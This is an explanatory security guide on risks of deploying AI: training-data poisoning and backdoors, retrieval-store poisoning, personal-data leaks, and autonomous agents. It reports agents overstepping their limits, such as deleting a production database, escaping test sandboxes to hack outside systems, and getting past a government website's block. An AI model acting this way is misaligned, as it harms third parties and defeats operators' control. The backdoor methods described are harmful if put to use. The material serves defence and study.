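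Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. It could put a service out of action, but a backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action, such as issuing a refund, may need far more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

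### From a web page to an agent's command

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through comments on other people's websites in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public web crawl. When they inserted poison into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall chance of about 0.13%.

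At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. That is feasible with automated posting, but the estimate assumes every comment section accepts the attacker's post, so the real number is probably higher.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a trigger could make an agent download and run an attacker's program, a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request at Anthropic.

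When 0.1% of the pretraining data (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, that share was 1.4%, based on a single training run. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poisoned data than making it output gibberish, although a backdoor that works only occasionally could still be worth planting in a widely used agent.

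The attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite after fine-tuning with poison that made models favour one company over a rival. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. This may be because ordinary training data contains many other opinions about companies but nothing that contradicts a rule about an obscure trigger. Neither team trained a model close to the size of the leading ones.

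### Fine-tuning data that looks clean

Poisoned fine-tuning data can look harmless even to somebody who knows about the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love the United Kingdom and give short answers to general questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country and trained other models on the rest. Those models still became unusually likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped this kind of attack. The defences included rewriting every answer and giving the filtering model a full description of the attack.

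In the main tests, however, the attacker had written the whole dataset. That is closer to the personnel department's situation, where a stranger supplied everything, than to one where a single contributor is dishonest. The proportion of poisoned examples also mattered. When the researchers mixed in clean data, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises trainers to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned data. This should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer, but Souly and colleagues found that even a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data made little difference to their own attack.

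Adding clean data can even strengthen a hidden trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model instructed to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the original lists alone don't show whether the trait goes with the name or the task, and the clean lists link it to the name. Adding unrelated data weakened the effect.

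A supplier's dataset could therefore pass a test on its own but become harmful once the shop adds its own examples, so the shop should test the model trained on the final mixture. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and intermediate model files can also make agents that write software run malicious code.

### Planted documents in a retrieval store

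False information can poison a retrieval store without containing any instructions. Suppose somebody adds a page to the shop's retrieval store saying that customers may return opened kettles for a year. The assistant repeats this as policy, and a prompt injection filter doesn't catch it because the page contains no instructions.

A large document store gives little protection against planted text, because that text competes only with other text on the same subject. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per targeted question in a store of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted text reached the top ten results for 86.4% of questions in a store of 100,000 passages and 74.2% in a store of 21 million.

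Filters for such documents have often been tested on easy cases. The released code for the PoisonedRAG attack copies the target question into the start of every planted text, which gives a filter an obvious clue. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that at least eight of 21 published evaluations used poison with the question in it. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the search still found 93% of the planted texts, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as deployed, so a buyer couldn't tell how many good documents it would discard.

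### Why RAND ranks training data first

In their July 2026 study for RAND, Alhajjar and colleagues also compared the weaknesses in each component, from the training data to the interfaces people use, and concluded that training data carried the greatest overall risk. Poisoned data stands out in their analysis because the weakness becomes part of the model and affects every deployment that uses it.

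The ranking is based on how the systems are built, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular model is poisoned. It is also more useful to developers than to their customers, because RAND recommends focusing security work on training data, input text, and retrieval systems, and a customer that rents its model can work only on the last two.

### Auditing by sampling

Somebody who does have the dataset might try reading a random sample. If a share *s* of the documents is poisoned, a sample of *n* documents misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*s* documents when *s* is small. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20.)

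| Share poisoned | Documents to read for a 95% chance of drawing one | Documents to read if the reader recognises one poisoned document in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 million |

One full-time reader would need about 25 years to read three million documents at a minute each. Software could read them much faster, but it would still have to recognise the poisoned ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. A random sample of about 150 would very probably have included a poisoned example. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge screened the whole set, but most of the configurations tried didn't identify any of the poisoned examples.

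Sampling a purchased dataset is still worth spending an afternoon on, since reading 300 documents will probably reveal any obvious problem that affects 1% of the dataset.

### Data the deployer controls

For its own data, the shop can apply most of what the NSA and its partners recommend. It should keep a provenance record showing where each document came from, who added it and what has changed since. The agencies suggest a signed database that lets people add new entries but not alter old ones. After an attack, the shop can use this record to find everything else from the same source, though the record doesn't establish that the source was honest.

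Hashes are particularly useful for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because some addresses expire and anyone can then buy them and replace the content. The agencies say that $1,000 often buys enough addresses to poison such a dataset, and that $60 is sometimes enough. Comparing each download with a hash taken when the list was made detects content that has since been replaced, but not documents that were already poisoned.

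Write access needs the most care in a retrieval store. The shop could let only two employees edit the returns policy, require each to approve the other's changes, and have the assistant answer policy questions only from the folder that holds the policy. Customers could still post reviews, but a false review could only mislead the assistant about a product. Nobody has time to approve every review, so the shop has to accept some of that risk.

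Rollback requires dated copies of the document store and a record of which documents the assistant used for each answer. With both, the shop can restore an earlier version and write to the customers who got wrong information. For a fine-tuned model, the shop also has to keep the weights from before the fine-tuning, since it can't remove the bad examples from the new weights.

### Data only the supplier can see

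Several of the agencies' measures are of no use to an organisation that only deploys a finished model.

| Measure in the 2025 guidance | Who can apply it |
|---|---|
| Filter malicious text out of web data | Whoever assembles the training set |
| Delay or randomise the copying of pages, so that attackers can't time their edits | The website that publishes the copies |
| Add clean examples | Whoever trains the model |
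| Require assurances and certification about training data | Any customer |
| Monitor inputs and outputs | Any deployer |

The agencies suggest that suppliers certify that their systems are free of "known compromised data", but a supplier can honestly do this while poisoned data remains undetected. It would help more if the supplier also described its sources, explained how it filters them, and promised to tell customers if it later found poisoned data. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, later guidance suggests contract terms including audit rights and a clear division of responsibility. A small business is unlikely to get audit rights from a large provider, but it can choose a provider that discloses more.

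Tests on the shop's own tasks can find poisoning that affects ordinary answers, such as a bias towards one brand of kettle, but they are poor at finding backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well on normal tasks as clean ones, so the test scores did not reveal the poisoning. Monitoring is also poor at finding backdoors. The agencies advise treating a sudden change in a model's performance as a possible attack, but a backdoor learned before the model's release causes no change until someone uses the trigger.

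The shop could also give the same case to a second model and send disagreements to an employee. This works only if the two models don't share poisoned training data. Two fine-tuned versions of one model probably would, and even separate developers may train on the same web pages. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public web crawl, supplies 97% of the documents in one well-known training set and all the documents in two others. Running two models costs about twice as much, so the shop might do it only for large refunds.

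Limiting the harm a wrong output can cause doesn't require finding the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because a backdoored agent still has to carry out a command to cause harm. They suggest running agents in an isolated environment with least privilege, and either allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. The shop's payment software could refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid or goes to a different card. The summariser runs no commands that could be blocked, so the personnel department should have managers read the original notes before they decide a grievance.

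## Personal data in prompts, stores and logs

The grievance notes that those managers read include employees' names and describe their illnesses and quarrels. After the summariser processes a note, parts of it may also be stored in the server's log and the nightly backup. AI deployments tend to create extra copies of personal data because a model needs readable text as input, and developers often set up the software around it to keep that text.

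### Where the data comes to rest

At the shop, a customer's name and address could end up in any of six places.

| Place | Who could read it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The application, the gateway and whoever runs the model | Until the model has answered, unless some program on the way saves it |
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose question brings up the document, and anyone with access to the store | Until somebody deletes the document and its entry in the search index |
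| Agent memory | Anyone in a later conversation that uses the saved notes | Often until somebody deletes it |
| Fine-tuned weights | Anyone with the file and, to a limited extent, anyone who can question the model | As long as a copy of the weights exists |
| Logs | Developers, support staff and anyone who takes over their accounts | The retention period, plus the life of any backups |
| Suppliers' systems | The supplier's staff, its subcontractors and anyone who breaks in | Whatever the supplier decides or the contract requires |

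Agent memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one conversation for use in later ones. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a kettle is a surprise present for someone at home. If the household shares an account, the agent may later mention the present to that person. The same mistake could do real harm if the purchase were a pregnancy test.

The search index of a retrieval store usually represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding. In 2023, Morris and colleagues built a program that recovered the exact text of 92% of 32-token passages from one type of embedding. Organizations should therefore treat the theft of an index as theft of the text it represents.

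Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that AI providers may keep prompts and replies for days, months or indefinitely. Some suppliers hold personal data without handling prompts. Shrivastava (2025), in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*, describes a data theft from Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI. The attacker exported names, email addresses and approximate locations linked to OpenAI API accounts, but no prompts or keys. An inventory that listed only companies that handle prompts would have missed Mixpanel.

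### Text that a model can recite

A model is trained to predict the next token, and for text it sees many times during training, the best prediction is an exact copy. This is called memorisation. Someone who later types the beginning of such a passage may get the rest word for word.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted 604 memorised training passages from GPT-2, including one person's name, phone number and postal address. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and began printing training text. The team collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200, and about 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

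More recent measurements show that the problem persists but varies widely between models. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues published tests in which they prompted four commercial models with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of the book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4%. But the web contains many copies of passages from that book and perhaps one copy of a given person's address, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would recite the address.

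A 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues gives a reason to expect that most one-off records are safe from exact recitation. They estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights could then hold about 3.6 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the many terabytes of text that developers use for pretraining. (The largest model in the experiments had about 1.5 billion weights, so this is an extrapolation.)

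That argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning data. If the shop fine-tuned the same model on 20,000 support conversations of two kilobytes each, the dataset would be only 40 megabytes, and developers often train on a small dataset several times over. Deleting one customer's conversations and retraining may put other customers' data at risk. Borkar and colleagues found in 2025 that removing some people's details from the training data can cause a model to memorise other people's.

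A shop would do better to keep customers' details in a database, where it can delete them, than to train a model on them. If it has to train on them, it could use differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to the training updates. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a 2025 model with a billion weights. The model showed no detectable memorisation in the company's tests, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

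### Whether a record was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a piece of text tests whether a model was trained on it. The attacker measures the probability the model assigns to the text and compares it with the probability assigned by similar models trained without it. An unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training set.

Learning that a record was in a model's training set can reveal personal information when the dataset covers a sensitive subject. For example, if the personnel department fine-tuned a model only on grievance notes, anyone who learned that the training set included a note about a particular employee would know that the employee was involved in a grievance.

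The attack works poorly on large pretraining sets. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried strong versions on models with up to a billion weights. Under realistic conditions, the attacks scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Small fine-tuning sets are probably easier targets, for the same reasons they are easier to memorise. An attacker also usually needs the model's token probabilities, which the shop has no reason to show customers.

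### Retrieval that ignores who is asking

A retrieval store can leak far more with much less effort. Suppose the personnel department adds a search function to its summariser, and a developer builds the index with an administrator's account, which can open every file. When a team leader asks how the company handled earlier complaints about shift swaps, the search ranks all passages by similarity to the question and returns the closest, including one about a colleague of the team leader.

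The model isn't at fault, since it received the passage as material for an answer and used it. Telling the model to withhold other teams' records doesn't solve the problem, because the confidential text is already in the prompt and a persistent user may persuade the model to reveal it. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes access rules inside the model as error-prone and often easy to subvert.

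### The McHire hiring chatbot

Some leaks from AI products don't involve the model. McHire is a website where people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants by chatting with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked for weaknesses in the site. They first tried prompt injection, which didn't work.

They then noticed a separate login for Paradox's own staff and guessed "123456" as both the username and the password. The login didn't require a second proof of identity, and it made them administrators of a test restaurant. When they opened a job application there, they saw that the browser requested it from the server by a number, which was a little above 64 million. They lowered the number, and the server returned another person's application, with the applicant's name, email address and phone number. The server checked that the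 user was logged in but not whether they were allowed to see that application. The same response contained a code that would let them log in as the applicant and read the chat with Olivia.

Carroll and Curry reported the flaws on 30 June. The password stopped working that evening, and Paradox fixed the second flaw by the next day. An attacker could have requested 64 million records, which news reports described as exposed. According to Paradox, the researchers opened seven records, five of which contained personal information, and nobody else got in. The company also said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed the account.

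A company that took applications through an ordinary web form, without any AI, could have made both mistakes. Closing unused accounts and requiring a second login factor would have kept the researchers out. A permission check on every record would have limited them to the test restaurant even after they logged in. Deleting old applications would have left fewer records to request.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

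Customers usually can't see what happens to a prompt after they send it. To find out, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* draws on the account that HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published on 19 November.

Each prompt contained canaries, which are planted secrets that no legitimate system would use. Some were unique web links, and others were working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, where Dragos could see every login attempt. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, its use showed that someone had read the prompt. Dragos could then look up the service and privacy setting used for that prompt.

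Dragos found attackers stealing prompts at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some within hours and used the keys to make tens of thousands of requests. Dragos also found sellers on an open marketplace for model access who offered the lowest prices, then logged and read what customers sent, which required no break-in. It also found that one person in France had entered passwords from two prompts into a login screen by hand.

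The third finding was that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in over half of the test prompts its models received from July to October. It opened the links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or for Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies after processing.

These observations are strong evidence that outsiders read the prompts. How they got hold of them is less certain.

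| What Dragos observed | What it inferred | How firm the inference is |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves used the secrets from every request sent to one provider in a few short windows in October, including some it rejected before running a model | The attacker copied requests as they entered the provider's systems | Plausible, but a stolen log of incoming requests could look the same |
| A single rented server used secrets sent to two different providers, almost at once | One attacker had broken into both | Likely, though one thief could have bought prompts from another |
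| A link appeared in a company chat in China 24 days after Dragos sent it, though Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters | Somebody had kept the full prompt | Very firm |
| Thieves took test prompts that providers processed alongside real ones | They copied real customers' prompts too | Very likely, but the canaries can't confirm it |

The study can't give an upper limit on theft, because a thief who copies prompts for the names in them and ignores the keys and links doesn't trigger a canary.

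OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

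ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the three providers OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* finds no link between the removals and those companies' statements. The statements are still useful because they describe different causes of exposure. ENTER.CO reports that stored samples of prompts leaked from Together AI after a coding agent exposed a credential, while an attacker broke into a Phala server that was processing live requests. Novita had no intruder, but a routing mistake sent some customers' prompts to the model developer MiniMax for more than five months.

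Shorter retention would have reduced the loss at Together AI, where thieves took stored prompts. It would have helped little at Phala, where the attacker was on the server that handled the requests, and it would not have changed Novita's routing.

### Controls, from strongest to weakest

The strongest control is to leave the data out. To decide on a refund, the shop's agent needs the price, the date and the courier's report, but not the customer's name or address. If the application supplies only those facts and an order number, a thief at any later point gets very little. This protects against every kind of leak described above, but it isn't possible when the task is about the personal details themselves, as with a grievance note.

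The next best option is a redactor, a program that deletes identifiers or replaces them with stand-ins such as "Employee A". It searches for regular patterns, such as card numbers, and usually uses a small model to find names. With stand-ins, the application keeps a list of the real names so it can restore them in the finished summary, and that list needs as much protection as the notes.

A redactor that finds 98% of identifiers would miss 2,000 of the 100,000 in a set of 50,000 messages with two identifiers each. If the misses are independent, they affect about 1,980 messages, or 4%, because each message has two identifiers the redactor could miss. A second redactor with the same success rate would leave only 40 identifiers if its errors were independent of the first one's. In practice, both redactors will probably miss an unusual surname or a misspelt street.

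Redaction also misses people whom the text identifies without naming them. A redactor would find nothing to remove in "the only night-shift driver with a broken leg", but everyone at the depot would know who it is. The shop should therefore treat redacted text as less sensitive but not anonymous.

Where the data has to stay readable, the application should check permissions at retrieval. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend keeping an access list for each document in the retrieval system. The application takes the user's identity from the login, never from the conversation, and searches only the passages this user may open, so the model doesn't receive any others and can't reveal them.

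This check works only if the permission lists are current and correct. If the index copies permissions once a night, someone who changed departments this morning can still search the old department's files. A folder shared with the whole company years ago passes the check, and the assistant makes it much easier to find. Summaries need the same access restrictions as the notes they came from. The personnel department can test all this by logging in as two employees and trying to get each one's records through the other's account.

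Tenant separation means keeping apart the data of different customers who use the same system. Permission checks on documents don't always cover temporary copies. For example, if a shop's AI assistant reuses saved answers to cut costs and looks them up by question alone, the second customer to ask "Where is my parcel?" may get the first one's address. In March 2023, a fault in a component that stored temporary data let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. Separate stores for each customer are safest. In a shared store, every entry and lookup has to include the customer's identity.

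Shorter retention reduces what an intruder can steal, though it doesn't prevent a break-in. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, a thief who copies the log once gets 365,000 conversations if the shop keeps them for a year and 30,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. Shorter retention barely hinders an intruder who stays and copies new messages. Deleting everything quickly also makes investigation harder, as the three-week theft from METR shows. The shop could delete the text of conversations after 30 days and keep the times, accounts and tool calls for longer.

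Encryption protects data on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection. It would not have stopped Carroll and Curry, because the server decrypted the records for anyone it accepted as an administrator. RAND says encryption in transit reduces membership inference, but someone allowed to question the model still gets the answers over that encrypted connection. Similarly, RAND's tamper-evident logs reveal changes but don't keep anyone from reading the logs.

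Contracts are the weakest control because the customer can't see whether the supplier complies. A contract should still set a retention period, forbid training on the customer's data, list subcontractors and require prompt notice of a breach. Abugharbia and colleagues suggest also asking what the supplier has done to keep the data out of its logs. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so one company's promise may not cover the next company that receives the data.

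Network Security Magazine advises customers of routing services to choose providers instead of accepting the default pool, and to check that privacy settings change where requests go. Customers can also copy Dragos's method on a small scale. A shop, for example, could invent a shopper with an email address used nowhere else and put those details in test prompts. Any message to that address would reveal a leak, though receiving none wouldn't prove the data was safe. OpenRouter is adapting the method for its own continuing tests.

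### What data protection law adds

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes several of these precautions legal duties. An organisation must protect personal data with security measures that suit the risk. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, the risks and the measures against them. The personnel department's summariser probably needs one because it applies new technology to sensitive information about employees, who can't easily refuse the processing.

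An organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check which rule is in force.

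A supplier that processes data on a customer's behalf must report a breach to the customer without undue delay, but its first report may leave out the details. Shrivastava reports that Mixpanel told OpenAI about the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and handed over the stolen dataset on 25 November. A company under the GDPR's deadline would have had to notify the authority long before it knew exactly whose data had been stolen. The regulation therefore lets organisations supply the information in stages.

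In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considered when a model itself contains personal data. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the training subjects' data from it and very unlikely that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. Both judgments must take into account every method that someone could reasonably be expected to use. Authorities decide case by case, so a developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence, such as the results of extraction attacks.

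A model that the shop fine-tunes on support conversations may therefore be personal data itself. If so, losing the model file could be a notifiable breach, and a customer's deletion request could apply to the weights, from which the shop cannot reliably remove one person's data.

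## Systems that act without a person approving each step

A deployment that only writes text can leak the personal data it holds, while one that acts on its own can also change that data, send messages or transfer money.

When the personnel department's summariser misreads a grievance, it writes a wrong sentence, which the manager can catch by reading the original note. Nobody reads the refund agent's output before it takes effect. The agent might misread a price of €49.00 as €4,900 and request a refund of that amount. The payment system accepts requests from the shop's own software, so it pays unless somebody has added a check that compares the refund with the price.

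An attacker can make a system take a wrong action by planting text in a review or an email, but an ordinary mistake can have the same effect. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report of a case with no attacker, in which an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer, who had nothing to do with it, off a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change.

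*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of actions that went well.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database, which holds customers' bookings. Tom's Hardware reported his account in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with its credentials. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This erased the live data and the backups stored on the same volume.

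AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent got the access it needed from a token in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token for one narrow job, but it worked for everything. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab adds that the token was long-lived and that Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no undo. Anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

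PocketOS used a three-month-old backup while Crane helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its API, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote at length that it had guessed instead of checking. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates an explanation of its past actions in the same way as any other text. The powerful token and the instant deletion are better established, since the customer and the hosting company both describe them.

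### Degrees of autonomy

How much autonomy a system has depends on what it may do, whether anyone can reverse it, and when a person sees it.

| Degree | What the system may do | When a person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write text or propose an action | Before anything happens |
| Approved action | Make a change that a person has confirmed | Before each change |
| Delayed action | Schedule a change for later | During the delay, if anyone looks |
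| Reviewed action | Make a change at once | Afterwards, in a log or a daily sample |
| Unreviewed action | Make a change at once | Only if somebody complains |

Reversibility has to be judged separately for each action. The shop can correct a wrong delivery address until the van leaves. It can recover a mistaken refund only if the customer cooperates, and it can't take back a sent email. Reversibility depends as much on the surrounding software as on the action, as Railway's two ways of deleting the same volume show.

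A single agent can therefore have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. The shop might let its agent look up orders without review, correct addresses with a review the same afternoon, and pay large refunds only after approval. An assessor should judge the agent by whichever of its irreversible actions is least supervised.

### What six agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They sort the risks of agents into five groups:

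- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, like a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way somebody set the system up. If software checks permissions only at start-up, for example, an attacker can keep using one that should have lapsed.
- Behaviour risks are about agents that reach a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they require a restart.
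- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent's invented answer can become another's input.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell which agent or person was behind an action.

One incident can belong to several groups, so the groups are more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify incidents. At PocketOS, the token was a privilege problem, the instant deletion was a design problem, and deleting a volume nobody had mentioned was a behaviour problem.

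The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it also gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and never reviews that access after launch. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments.

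An attacker who takes over a minor tool can use it to make an agent commit fraud through actions that the agent is authorized to take but the attacker is not. An agent misused in this way is called a confused deputy. In the logs, the fraud looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, so it takes longer to discover. Vetting the minor tool might prevent this attack. Narrowing the agent's access would limit the damage whichever tool the attacker took over.

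### Whether the advice is too strict

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the shop's refund agent, which pays out money and reads customers' addresses.

There is a good case that the rule is too strict for agents already in wide use. The agencies say in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They later recommend that high-stakes actions require a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if everyone followed the rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring by April. An organisation in that position needs to know how to make sensitive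 work safer, and may ignore advice not to use agents for it. The rule also doesn't account for the risks of the alternative, such as mistakes made by employees who process refunds.

The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until practices and standards mature, mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. Existing evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions, and an agent may behave differently during a test. Controls designed for human staff also don't always work for agents, and a fault in one component can spread to others.

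Incidents since May have mostly strengthened the agencies' case, because even the leading developers lost control of agents and sometimes took weeks to notice. But the rule makes more sense applied to each action than to a whole agent. The agencies lean toward this view too, since they recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and increasing autonomy in stages.

The shop could have its agent draft refunds for a month while employees make the decisions, then let it pay the smallest ones without approval. Even if the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 drafts, its true error rate could still be up to about 0.3%, so the first refunds it pays without approval should be small enough for the shop to afford losing them.

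### Agents that reached outside organisations

In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, an agent got out of its controlled environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI said the agent was trying to meet the goal of the test (FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*, 2026). The company later found that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). Two independent research firms published reports on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so the public record no longer depends on the company alone.

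The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had compromised real systems at three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out of it. They had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

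Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, on tasks that reward persistence in getting around obstacles. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a shop's agent would do something similar.

In a June incident closer to ordinary use, OpenAI researchers had an agent collect information about public spending on medicine. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* reports that the agent tried several techniques and gained access to non-public files on an Australian government statistics site. Investigators had found no evidence that it reached personal information. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese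 said the agent looked for ways around the site's block.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory on similar cases on 15 October. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that agents under evaluation had used exposed credentials to read Indian organisations' business records, including personal data. None of the organisations noticed, and they found out only because the developers reviewed their own records and disclosed the access. A government official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited. The advisory also covers the separate problem of criminals deliberately using agents for attacks.

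### When a task is blocked

Several of these incidents began when an agent couldn't do its task in the expected way. At PocketOS the credentials didn't match, and in Australia the website blocked access. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected settings from the whole computer, exposing live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, leaking production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system.

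Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that each task is possible, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. A deployer can't confirm this for every customer request, but it can give the agent an acceptable way to fail. The shop could add a tool that passes a case to an employee, and tell the agent to use it whenever a record is missing or a system denies access. The tool takes little effort to add, but it only works if the model calls it, so the shop still needs limits that ordinary software enforces.

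### Identity, credentials and permission checks

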